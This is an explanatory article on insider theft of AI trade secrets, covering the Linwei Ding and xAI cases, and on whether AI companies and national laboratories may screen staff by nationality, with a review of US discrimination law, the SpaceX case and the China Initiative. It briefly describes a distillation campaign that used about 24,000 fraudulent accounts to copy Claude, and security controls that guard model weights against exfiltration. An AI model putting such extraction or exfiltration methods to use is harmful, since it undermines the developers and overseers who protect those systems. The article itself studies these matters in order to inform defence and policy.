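Judge Vince Chhabria had earlier let the espionage charges go ahead, but called the idea that Ding meant to benefit China, and not just himself, "dubious", as PYMNTS reported. His main objection after the trial was that prosecutors had told the jury the theft ended in April 2023, but their evidence of plans to work with state bodies came from that September and October. On 20 August 2026 he overturned all seven espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic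 espionage by US judge* (2026). He had already found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and his company.

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google*).

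The case is good evidence that a Chinese engineer could take valuable secrets from a well-protected company and use them to seek funding in China. It is much weaker evidence that the Chinese state directs such thefts, because Ding applied to the talent plan himself, after he had copied the files. This may not reassure Google much, since a Chinese start-up that succeeded with Google's designs could have sold the result to anyone, including the government.

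### xAI's accusation against Xuechen Li

The other prominent case involves a move to an American rival. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a Chinese national and one of its first 20 or so engineers. The company alleged that he copied confidential information about its Grok chatbot to a personal system on 25 July, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI. He had recently sold about $7 million of xAI stock. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI also said Li had admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present.

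xAI says its standard monitoring found the copying on 11 August, about two weeks after Li resigned, as The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI* reports. That is far quicker than Google's discovery of Ding's main theft, but still too late to stop the files leaving.

At a hearing on 2 September, Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order. The lawyer objected that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself if prosecutors brought charges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Such an order protects the company while the case continues but does not decide whether the accusation is true.

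xAI then sued OpenAI as well. It said OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees to get at its secrets, and named a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, alongside Li. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, in a passage quoted by Brittain (2026), in *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*. xAI tried again, and in June she dismissed the case for good. She found that asking a candidate about past projects is a routine part of hiring, and that treating it as encouragement to steal would put every employer at risk, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains.

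OpenAI says Li never worked there and that it neither wanted nor had xAI's secrets, according to Konduparty (2026). Lin's rulings cleared OpenAI of xAI's claims but did not decide whether Li or Fraiture took anything, and both accusations remain unproved.

### How many thefts are known

Few theft cases are on the public record. If self-driving cars count as AI, at least seven employees of American technology companies have been accused by name in court since 2018.

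| Accused | Employer | Where the secrets allegedly went | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Google | His own start-up in China | Jury convicted him of theft; he is appealing |
| Xuechen Li | xAI | OpenAI | Unproved |
| Jimmy Fraiture | xAI | OpenAI | Unproved |
| Anthony Levandowski | Google | Uber | Pleaded guilty; 18-month sentence, then a pardon |
| Three engineers on Apple's car project | Apple | Chinese car companies or their subsidiaries | One pleaded guilty; one left for China before his arrest |

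Levandowski, a French-American engineer, took self-driving car secrets from Google as he moved to Uber. Rosenblatt (2020) called the case one of Silicon Valley's highest-profile criminal cases in *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021.

The table gives a minimum number of cases, because companies may settle quietly to avoid embarrassment and the most skilful thieves are the least likely to appear in it. The total also depends on which cases are included. For example, X Corp., Musk's social media company, has accused a former lead engineer of taking six million lines of code to start her own business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Sues Former Engineer Alleging Trade Secret Theft* (2025), but that code runs a social network and the accusation is unproved.

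Four of the seven cases involve a Chinese destination. Chinese citizens are a large part of the AI workforce, so several Chinese defendants would be likely even if nationality made no difference. Prosecutors may also look harder at cases with a link to China, which would raise the number further. Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations.

### Theft from outside the company

No rule about employees' citizenship would have prevented a theft from OpenAI in early 2023, when an outside hacker broke into the company's internal messaging system and took details of its designs from staff discussions. The New York Times reported the theft the following year. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the FBI.

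It also wouldn't prevent distillation, which means copying a model through its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House has accused China of distillation on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. By volume, this is far more than any known insider has taken.

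Insiders can still take things that distillation can't provide. Somebody who copies a model's answers can imitate its abilities but doesn't get its weights, its training methods or the chip designs that Ding took. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that some of the most valuable secrets in AI are worth $100 million and fit into a few lines of code. An employee could memorise one of those and leave without any log recording the theft.

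Model weights can also leak without espionage. In January 2024 a version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer.

### The argument from Chinese law and pressure on families

Supporters of stricter rules for Chinese citizens argue that Beijing can compel even honest people to help its intelligence agencies. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and lets intelligence agencies ask them for help. A Chinese engineer in San Francisco who refuses such a request could in theory be breaking Chinese law, while an Indian or Canadian colleague has no such duty.

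Pressure on relatives probably matters more than the statute. An engineer's parents in China may depend on the state for a pension, a business licence or permission to travel. In 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a Chinese campaign to force a former official living in New Jersey to return home. The organisers had flown his elderly father to the United States to pressure him. The campaign was not aimed at obtaining technology, but the same methods could work on somebody with access to an AI model.

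Recruitment schemes like the Shanghai talent plan add an incentive by offering salaries, research funds and laboratory space. Many participants break no law, and other countries also try to attract their scientists home. The worry is that applicants have an obvious reason to promise to bring more than they are entitled to.

The strongest part of the argument is how much harm a single theft could do. A company can recover from the loss of a chip design, but nobody can take back the weights of a dangerous model once somebody has copied them. If one theft could give a hostile state a powerful tool for cyberattacks, a small difference in risk between two groups of employees might justify treating them differently. The small number of known cases doesn't refute this, because a government would want to prevent a theft that hasn't happened yet.

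### What nationality can and can't predict

An example with invented numbers shows why people can reasonably disagree about excluding Chinese citizens. Suppose a company employs 500 Chinese citizens and 2,000 other people, and that one in 500 of the Chinese citizens will steal something important, compared with one in 5,000 of the others. The company should expect 1 theft by Chinese citizens and 0.4 by everyone else. Excluding Chinese citizens would prevent about 70% of the expected thefts, but it would also exclude 499 innocent people for each thief.

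The calculation uses a tenfold difference in risk, and nobody has good evidence for a number like that. It also leaves out the likelihood that a foreign intelligence service that could no longer recruit Chinese staff would approach other people instead. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who sold secrets to Chinese intelligence, was an American citizen and had held a Top Secret clearance.

Some of the most serious recent thefts outside AI don't fit a simple rule about nationality. Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of an American defence contractor when he sold its hacking tools to a Russian broker. His 87-month prison sentence, reported in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager of U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, was about seven times as long as Ding's. Australia is one of the closest US allies, so a rule aimed at rival countries would not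 have excluded him. In a separate case about semiconductor designs, an Israeli citizen working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiracy, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, transferred more than 3,600 files from a company that developed sensors for detecting missiles, and was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. His ties to China support the case for citizenship limits, but he was a citizen of both the United States and China, so American export law treated him as a US person rather than a foreign national.

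Prosecutors called Ding a Chinese national, which could mean he held either a visa or a green card. If he had a green card, the deemed-export rule did not apply to him. If he had a visa, Google might have needed a licence to let him see some of the material, but a licence would not have stopped him from copying the files.

His behaviour was far more informative than his citizenship. He copied confidential files to a personal account, secretly took a second job, had a colleague scan his badge and presented his company in Beijing while still working for Google. Any of these acts would have been just as suspicious in an American engineer. Foreign ties are still relevant, since several of the acts involved China. Most Chinese employees don't have an undisclosed job with a Chinese competitor, but having one is a warning sign.

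In the Ding case, Google recorded the relevant behaviour but missed most of it for 19 months, and it found out largely because of a tip. This weakens the argument for relying on monitoring, but the case is better evidence for improving monitoring than for keeping more people out, since a company that misses a year of uploads by a Chinese engineer would presumably miss them from anybody.

### What companies are known to do

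Google's security arrangements are unusually well documented because prosecutors had to show that it protected its secrets. It logged file transfers, compared where employees logged in with where their badges were used, and limited the most sensitive material to people whose jobs required it. It also automatically reduced network access for staff travelling to China, North Korea, Iran and certain other countries, regardless of their citizenship.

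The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google, OpenAI and other technology companies were vetting staff and applicants more closely because of concern about Chinese espionage. The companies did not publish the details. OpenAI also advertised that year for an "insider risk investigator" to look for suspicious activity by its own people.

OpenAI went further in 2025, according to the Financial Times. It divided sensitive projects into what staff called "tents". Before discussing a project in a shared office, employees had to make sure everyone within earshot was in its tent. The company also kept some technology on computers with no internet connection, blocked unapproved outside connections, and installed fingerprint scanners on certain rooms. These measures restrict engineers outside a project regardless of their citizenship.

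Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. One requires a second person to approve access to model weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so a thief would need a long time to get such a large file out and the company would be more likely to notice. At the time, Anthropic did not require these controls to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

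Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly recommends stronger protection for a model's weights as its dangerous abilities increase. The framework covers model security and sets no condition on the nationality of the people who work on a model.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for security clearances in job notices for staff who work with government customers on classified systems, which in practice restricts those jobs to US citizens. Testers of biological, nuclear or cyber risks need a clearance only if their work involves classified information, which is most likely for nuclear weapons. A notice may also list a clearance as preferred rather than required, in which case foreign applicants can apply but are at a disadvantage.

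### Leopold Aschenbrenner's account

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. Two months later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" against theft by foreign actors. He said he shared the memo with some board members after a serious security incident, and that human resources then gave him a formal warning and told him that worrying about Chinese Communist Party espionage was racist and unconstructive.

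According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was a leak. He had sent a planning document about safety to three outside researchers for comment, and said he had removed anything sensitive first. He also said the company told him the security memo was a major reason it fired him instead of just warning him again.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns he raised, including those to the board, "did not lead to his separation". The company also disagreed with his description of its security and said it had dealt with the 2023 hack and told the board about it before he joined.

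No independent evidence has settled which account of the firing is right. Aschenbrenner's account, even if accurate, is about weak security and how managers reacted to criticism of it. He did not identify any Chinese employee who had stolen anything. But his account does suggest a difficulty for companies. Staff may not report a genuine problem if they believe that any mention of China will bring an accusation of racism, and companies whose managers encourage suspicion of Chinese colleagues may lose good people who have done nothing wrong.

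Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told the New York Times that the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and had to work out some risks that came with this. Most AI companies probably take a similar position, though few have stated it so plainly.

### Rumours about Chinese applicants

Engineers have repeated claims that American AI companies quietly avoid hiring Chinese citizens for sensitive teams. None of the leading companies has published such a rule, and Chinese researchers have held senior technical jobs at several of them. But a written ban would be risky under discrimination law, so the lack of one is only weak evidence against the claims.

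Managers could avoid some candidates even without a company policy. A manager who worries about slow export licences may also have read about Ding and become nervous. The candidate would get the same polite rejection as other unsuccessful applicants and have no way to know the reason.

Chinese researchers may also avoid certain companies. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025. He wrote that about 40% of his reason for leaving was that he strongly disagreed with Anthropic's statements about China, which had included the phrase "adversarial nation". He did not say that Anthropic had restricted his work.

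A proper test of the rumours would compare how often companies interview and hire Chinese citizens with how often they interview and hire equally qualified people of other nationalities, separately for sensitive and ordinary teams. The companies have most of the necessary records but do not publish them.

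## The SpaceX lawsuit and the legal limits on screening by nationality

Export rules don't require American employers to hire only citizens, or only citizens and green card holders, though some employers tell applicants that they do. An employer that restricts hiring on this basis may break discrimination law. In 2023 the Justice Department accused SpaceX of using export rules as a reason to exclude refugees and people with asylum ("asylees"). It dropped the case in 2025, before any judge had decided whether the accusation was true. The law behind the case still applies to AI companies, but it protects green card holders much better than engineers on work visas.

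### Citizenship status and national origin

The U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* (Section 1324b), which Congress added to immigration law in 1986, forbids employers with more than three staff from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire or fire. It protects US citizens and nationals, refugees, asylees and most green card holders. It does not protect people on temporary visas such as the H-1B, so this section allows an employer to refuse to consider them.

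Green card holders lose section 1324b's protection against citizenship discrimination if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, usually after five years as permanent residents. This can particularly affect Chinese citizens, because some hesitate to give up their citizenship. An engineer who has held a green card for ten years without applying is still a US person under export law, but section 1324b lets an employer reject her for not being a citizen.

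Employers may discriminate by citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. They may also choose a citizen over an equally qualified non-citizen. The ban on citizenship discrimination covers hiring and firing but does not mention assignments, so it may not help a green card holder whose employer moves him off a sensitive team because he isn't a citizen.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by national origin, meaning the country a person or their ancestors came from, in assignments as well as hiring. It protects visa holders too. In 1973 the Supreme Court decided in *Espinoza v. Farah* that Title VII does not forbid discrimination by citizenship as such. A citizenship rule is still unlawful if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin.

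Title VII has a national-security exception that lets an employer reject someone who has not met a security requirement the government imposes on the job under a statute or presidential order. For example, a company can turn down an applicant who fails to get a clearance the job legally requires. The exception does not let a company reject applicants born in China because the company itself believes they are more likely to steal.

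Section 1981, a nineteenth-century civil rights law, may also protect visa holders. Some federal courts have read it to bar private employers from discriminating against non-citizens, but others disagree.

### The accusation against SpaceX

The Justice Department's *Complaint* covers hiring from September 2018 to May 2022. It alleges that SpaceX discouraged refugees and asylees from applying and rejected those who did. The department began investigating in May 2020. Less than three weeks later, Musk posted that "US law requires at least a green card to be hired at SpaceX". Recruiters repeated this in at least 14 advertisements and other online messages. In the chat at a Georgia Tech careers event with about 700 participants, a recruiter said that the company could employ only citizens and permanent residents. A SpaceX engineer wrote in the same chat that applicants for another job had to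 be citizens.

SpaceX's application form had separate boxes for refugees and asylees, so recruiters could see who they were. According to the Justice Department, recruiters repeatedly rejected them with a code that meant they were ineligible under ITAR, the rules on military technology, including one asylee with more than nine years of relevant engineering experience. In other cases, recruiters chose a neutral code, such as one for missing qualifications, while a manager noted that the real reason was immigration status. The jobs at SpaceX included cooks, baristas and dishwashers as well as rocket engineers.

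SpaceX hired more than 10,000 people in that period, of whom only one had identified as an asylee and none as a refugee. It hired the asylee about four months after learning of the investigation.

### The export-control defence

SpaceX denied discriminating against anyone. In its *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2023), from a separate suit against the government, SpaceX said it had hired hundreds of non-citizens, including some who needed special permission under ITAR. It also said every employee has access to controlled technology, which could explain why it checked the status of baristas. A single ITAR violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

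Both sides accepted that refugees and asylees count as US persons, which means that Musk's post was wrong about the law. SpaceX argued that many applicants who tick the refugee or asylee box have neither status, and that relying on that answer to hire them could break export law. That risk justifies asking for documents before someone starts work, but it is a poor reason to reject an applicant without asking.

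SpaceX also pointed out that only about 1% of applications lead to a hire. Its own figures allow a rough check of whether this explains the result. About 170 of the 72,000 applications for jobs at its Texas launch site came from people who identified themselves as refugees or asylees. If the share was similar across the company, refugees and asylees sent about 2,500 of its 1,084,000 applications, and at the usual rate about 25 of those would have led to a job. Even if nine in ten of these applicants had identified themselves that way by mistake, SpaceX should have hired two or three. The Texas site may not be typical and the applicants may have been less qualified than average, so the figures can't prove discrimination, and the recruiters' written reasons are stronger evidence.

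### The constitutional challenge and the dismissal

Administrative judges in the Justice Department hear cases under section 1324b without a jury. SpaceX sued in a federal court in Texas in September 2023 to stop the proceedings. It argued that the judge's appointment was unconstitutional, that the law made her too hard to dismiss, that the case belonged in an ordinary court and that the company had a right to a jury.

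Judge Rolando Olvera blocked the case on 8 November over how the administrative judge was supervised. JURIST's *US federal court blocks DOJ proceedings against SpaceX* (2023) explains that the Constitution requires the Attorney General to supervise officials of this rank, but section 1324b made their decisions final within the department. Four weeks earlier, the department had tried to fix this with a rule letting the Attorney General review such decisions. Olvera found that SpaceX's claims to a right to an ordinary court and a jury were unlikely to succeed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp v. Bell*. He also refused to block the case over the administrative judge's protection from dismissal. His order was preliminary and did not address how SpaceX treated refugees.

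The case then stalled for 15 months. In February 2025, a month after President Trump returned to office, the department moved to drop it "with prejudice", meaning it could not bring the same claims again. The *Order Confirming Dismissal* (2025) from OCAHO, the office that employs the administrative judges, records that SpaceX never had to file an answer to the accusation. The Texas court closed the company's own suit on 3 March because there was no longer a case to block.

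Musk was a senior adviser to the president when the Justice Department moved to drop the case, which raised suspicion of favouritism. Neither the department nor SpaceX immediately commented, according to Axios' *DOJ moves to drop discrimination suit against Musk's SpaceX* (2025). The department was losing in Texas, which gave it a legal reason to drop the case, but it could have appealed.

SpaceX avoided a ruling on its conduct, but that should give other employers little reassurance. Olvera's order stopped only the proceedings against SpaceX. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Can Probe Walmart Inc. Workplace Immigration Violations* (2025) reported that in July 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the same administrative judges' protection from dismissal in a case about Walmart's immigration records. SpaceX had won on a different argument, which another employer could still try.

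After the Justice Department sued, SpaceX changed its job advertisements to say that refugees and asylees could apply, as could anyone able to get the necessary permission from the State Department.

### General Motors and the cost of a mistake

In April 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000, retrain its staff and accept monitoring to settle a similar case with the Justice Department. The carmaker had required green card holders to show a valid foreign passport before they could start work, although export law treats them like citizens. It had also combined its export check with the separate check that every American employer makes on permission to work, so it demanded particular documents from new non-citizen staff who were legally free to choose which ones to show.

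The Justice Department took the same view of export law during Trump's first term, when it settled with Honda Aircraft. The company had misunderstood the ITAR and the EAR, so it limited some job advertisements to citizens and others to citizens and green card holders. Department officials urged other employers to review their duties.

Employers can lawfully check workers' export status. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) advises them to ask only people whose jobs involve controlled items, explain why they are asking, and keep the documents separate from the work-permission file. Job advertisements should not say that export rules require a particular citizenship. The law firm Pillsbury warned that these expectations may make it harder for companies to comply with export controls.

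The penalties give a nervous employer a reason to exclude too many people. When SpaceX sued, the civil penalty for a first violation of section 1324b was between $557 and $4,465 per person, though a judge could also order the employer to hire the victims and award them back pay. The fine for one export violation could be hundreds of times as large, and managers could go to prison. A rejected applicant also has only 180 days to file a charge and may never learn why they were rejected.

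### Four applicants for a job handling model weights

Suppose four people apply for an engineering job guarding model weights at an AI company in San Francisco: a US citizen, a Chinese citizen with a green card, an asylee from Iran, and a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa. The table shows how their positions differ, assuming the green card holder has met the deadline for seeking citizenship.

| Applicant | Protected from citizenship-status discrimination | If the weights need a licence for China and Iran | If a government contract requires a US citizen |
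|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Yes | No licence needed | Eligible |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | Yes | No licence needed | Company may refuse |
| Iranian asylee | Yes | No licence needed | Company may refuse |
| Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa | No | Licence needed | Company may refuse |

If no contract requires a citizen, the company can lawfully choose the US citizen over the green card holder or the asylee based on citizenship only when the two candidates are equally qualified. A licence requirement for the weights would not change this, because all three are US persons. A company that responded to another order like the one in June by hiring only citizens would be doing much the same thing that the Justice Department accused SpaceX of doing.

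Section 1324b does not protect the visa holder, so the company may reject him under a general policy of not hiring people on temporary visas for this job, or because it can't wait for an export licence. But if it accepts Indian and Canadian visa holders and turns away only Chinese ones, he could argue under Title VII that the real reason was his national origin.

The company would reply that it was avoiding the licence requirement, which depends on citizenship. That reply would be hard to defend if the company also rejected a Chinese-born Canadian, because the EAR counts him as Canadian and the licence requirement for China would not explain the rejection. The company would have a better defence if the job involved military technical data, because ITAR also counts past citizenships.

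Title VII protects all four applicants but lets the company ask each of them about outside jobs, foreign funding and contacts with foreign officials. An undisclosed salary from a Chinese competitor is a lawful reason to reject any of them. Questions about relatives abroad are harder to defend, because the answers count mainly against immigrants. The company would need to show that these questions relate closely to the job's risks and use them the same way for everyone.

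Section 1324b also protects US citizens by barring employers from favouring visa holders over them. Facebook paid about $14 million in a settlement over its use of H-1B visas and green cards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch*.

### California's law on background reports

A company might want to hire an outside firm to find out whether any of the four has ties to a foreign government. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires written disclosure and consent for such reports and lets the applicant ask for a copy. If an employer or firm breaks the act, applicants can sue it for their losses or $10,000, whichever is greater.

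In *Stealth Stealing*, written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Lyons (2026) asked Congress to override the act. Tom Lyons spent his career at the CIA and co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities resist economic espionage. He argued that the act in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence, because they should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it is about. The concern is reasonable if the applicant works for a foreign intelligence service, because a copy of the report could reveal what investigators know and who told them, and help the service prepare its next applicant.

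The act does not prevent these checks outright, however, and it applies mainly to reports that employers buy from outside firms. A company can still interview applicants about foreign ties or call their referees itself. The act does make it difficult for an outside specialist to investigate applicants secretly, and small AI companies without their own security staff probably need such specialists most.

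If Congress overrode the whole act, applicants in California would lose their state-law rights to know about an investigation, refuse it and read the result. The right to a copy may matter most to Chinese applicants. Many people in China share names, especially when written in the Latin alphabet, so an investigator could easily confuse an engineer with a namesake at a military university. Without a copy of the report, she couldn't point out the mistake. She would get an ordinary rejection, and the next company that bought the same report may reject her too. Discrimination law would still forbid a company to reject her for her origin, but she would have much less evidence that it had.

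Overriding the California act would probably not give Lyons the secrecy he wants, because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires written notice and consent for background reports from outside firms. Under the same federal act, employers must generally give applicants a copy of a report before rejecting them because of it. Congress would have to change that law as well.

Just Security proposes a narrower override, which would suspend only the procedural rules and only for defined sensitive AI jobs. Most applicants would be unaffected, but an engineer applying to guard model weights would still lose her rights under those rules. Congress could reduce the harm by letting her see a summary of the findings without their sources, or by letting an independent official hear her objections. Federal agencies could also help with the vetting and keep the most sensitive findings to themselves,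 though mistakes in a government file might be even harder for applicants to correct.

Lyons does not propose to exclude Chinese citizens. He told the senators that they are often the first victims of Beijing's methods, and that America's ability to attract Chinese talent is one of its most decisive advantages. But he wants mandatory foreign-influence checks for every federal contractor and grant recipient, which would cover many more people than the few who can copy a model's weights.

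## The China Initiative and the proposed ban at US national laboratories

The Justice Department's China Initiative ran from November 2018 to February 2022 and led to investigations of many scientists of Chinese origin in the United States. It did not bar anyone from a job, but it affected enough universities that researchers could measure how scientists react when a government treats ties to one country as a warning sign. In January 2026 eleven senators asked for a much stricter policy, a ban on Chinese nationals at all 17 Energy Department national laboratories, some of which test AI models.

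### The initiative's aims and its cases

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative as a response to Chinese hacking, economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. One of its goals was to deal with "non-traditional collectors", meaning people such as university researchers who the Justice Department thought were passing technology to China.

Some cases concerned stolen trade secrets, hacking from inside China or breaches of export law. Others were "research integrity" cases, which alleged that a scientist had hidden a Chinese job, grant or military connection from a university, a funding agency or the visa authorities. These cases did not have to involve secret technology.

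The Justice Department never defined a China Initiative case or published a complete list, so any count of the outcomes is approximate. MIT Technology Review built the best-known database and in December 2021 reported 77 cases against 148 people, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. Many of the rest were in China and would probably never face trial, and others were still awaiting trial.

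Dismissals and acquittals were most common in the research integrity cases. In July 2021 prosecutors dropped charges against five visiting scientists accused of hiding links to the Chinese military. Courts also overturned some convictions. A jury convicted Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, on four counts in 2022, but the trial judge threw out three of them and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024.

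### The prosecution of Anming Hu

Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian citizen, researched nanotechnology at the University of Tennessee. FBI agents followed him and his son for nearly two years and found no spying. One agent admitted at Hu's trial that he had wrongly told the university Hu was connected to the Chinese military and had used false information to get Hu onto the no-fly list.

In 2020 prosecutors instead charged Hu with fraud, alleging that he had hidden a part-time job at a Beijing university from NASA, which by law may not fund work with Chinese institutions. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu on every count. The judge found no evidence that Hu had meant to cheat NASA, which had received the research it paid for. By then Hu had spent more than a year under house arrest and lost his job at a US university, which later rehired him.

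Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, an MIT engineer and US citizen, of leaving Chinese connections out of a grant application to the Energy Department. They dropped the charges in January 2022, after learning that the department had not required him to disclose those connections.

### What its defenders say it prevented

The initiative's supporters cite espionage cases such as that of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's main civilian intelligence service who tried to obtain jet engine technology from GE Aviation by inviting its engineers to China. American agents lured him to Belgium, which extradited him, and a judge in Ohio sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The Justice Department also said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions involved conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, though that share depends partly on where investigators look.

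Supporters also credit the initiative with deterrence. John Demers, who ran the Justice Department's national security division, said in December 2020 that more than 1,000 researchers with ties to the Chinese military had left the United States after that summer's arrests. Nobody knows how many of them would have stolen anything, or how many thefts the arrests prevented. Universities began checking foreign jobs and grants much more carefully.

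Most of the China Initiative's clearest successes were cases that prosecutors could have brought without a country-specific programme. They were still able to charge the former Google engineer Linwei Ding in 2024, two years after the initiative closed.

Demers's successor, Matthew Olsen, ended the initiative on 23 February 2022. He said his review had found no sign of racial bias in the department's decisions, but he accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful impression that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Prosecutors would keep pursuing Chinese espionage under a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea, and senior officials would examine research grant cases more closely before anyone was charged. The House of Representatives voted in September 2024 to set up a similar programme, but the Senate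 did not take up the bill.

### What the studies found

Between December 2021 and March 2022, *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2022; published in PNAS in 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin who held tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. About 72% did not feel safe as researchers, 42% were afraid to do research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

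Xie and colleagues report that computer scientists and engineers were especially likely to consider avoiding federal grants. This matters for AI safety because a researcher who avoids government money will probably also avoid a government testing project, even one legally open to them.

The survey is good evidence that scientists were afraid, but much weaker evidence of what they did as a result. Worried scientists may have been more willing to respond. There was no earlier survey to compare it with, and many Asian Americans had other reasons to feel unsafe during the pandemic. Scientists who thought about leaving also may not have left.

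To measure actual departures, Xie and colleagues tracked the institutions that authors list on their papers, using a database of more than 200 million publications. More than 1,400 scientists of Chinese origin switched from an American affiliation to a Chinese one in 2021, about 22% more than the year before. But the number had been rising for years before 2018, while China spent heavily on recruiting scientists from abroad. We can't tell from the increase alone whether scientists left out of fear, for better jobs in China, or to be near elderly parents when the borders were closed.

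*The impact of U.S.–China tensions on U.S. science* (Jia, Roberts, Wang and Yang, 2024) studied over 113,000 American life scientists from 2010 to 2021, comparing those who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began investigating foreign ties in 2018, the first group's output fell relative to the second's, and the gap was larger when the study took citations into account. The decline was larger in fields with more NIH funding and more Chinese collaboration.

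The NIH campaign overlapped with the Justice Department's but was separate from it, and had a wider effect on ordinary academic life. According to the journal Science, the agency questioned universities about 246 scientists, of whom 103 lost their jobs. Few of them were criminally charged.

Both groups in the study went through the pandemic, so general disruption can't explain the gap between them. But China's borders were closed for unusually long, which could have hurt joint work with Chinese laboratories more than with German ones. The study is about medicine and biology, and an AI researcher who needs only a computer might lose less when a collaboration ends.

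Flynn, Glennon, Murciano-Goroff and Xiao (2024) avoid most of the pandemic problem in *Building a Wall Around Science*. They found that between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to choose an American doctoral programme, and those who did come became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead of China, so Chinese recruitment is unlikely to explain the change. They also estimated that hostility towards China reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2% to 6%. But the initiative began only in late 2018, so these results reflect several years of worsening relations, including tighter visas, as well as the prosecutions.

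*Changes in co-publication patterns among China, the European Union (28)* (2022) reaches a similar view using counts of joint papers, and concludes that politics affected US-Chinese cooperation more than the pandemic did. Aghion and colleagues (2023) also found losses in China. They compared researchers there who had American co-authors with others who had European ones, and found that the average quality of the first group's papers fell after the initiative began. Someone who wants to slow Chinese science could count that decline as a success.

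Based on these studies, official suspicion probably drove some scientists away and made others less productive. The studies can't show how much of this damage the initiative itself caused. The measured effect on output was fairly small, so the evidence doesn't support the strongest claims about a lost generation of scientists.

### The senators' letter

The senators, all Republicans, wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright on 13 January 2026 (full text in Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). They asked him to stop the laboratories giving Chinese nationals access to "any national laboratory site, information, or technology". They were mainly worried about the Genesis Mission, a programme President Trump launched in November 2025 to use the national laboratories for AI-driven research.

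About 3,200 Chinese nationals received such access in the 2024 fiscal year, not counting those with green cards. The senators argued that better vetting would not be enough, because the department's counterintelligence office can't keep up with the number of people, and because China hides people's links to the Communist Party and can force even honest scientists to hand over what they have learned.

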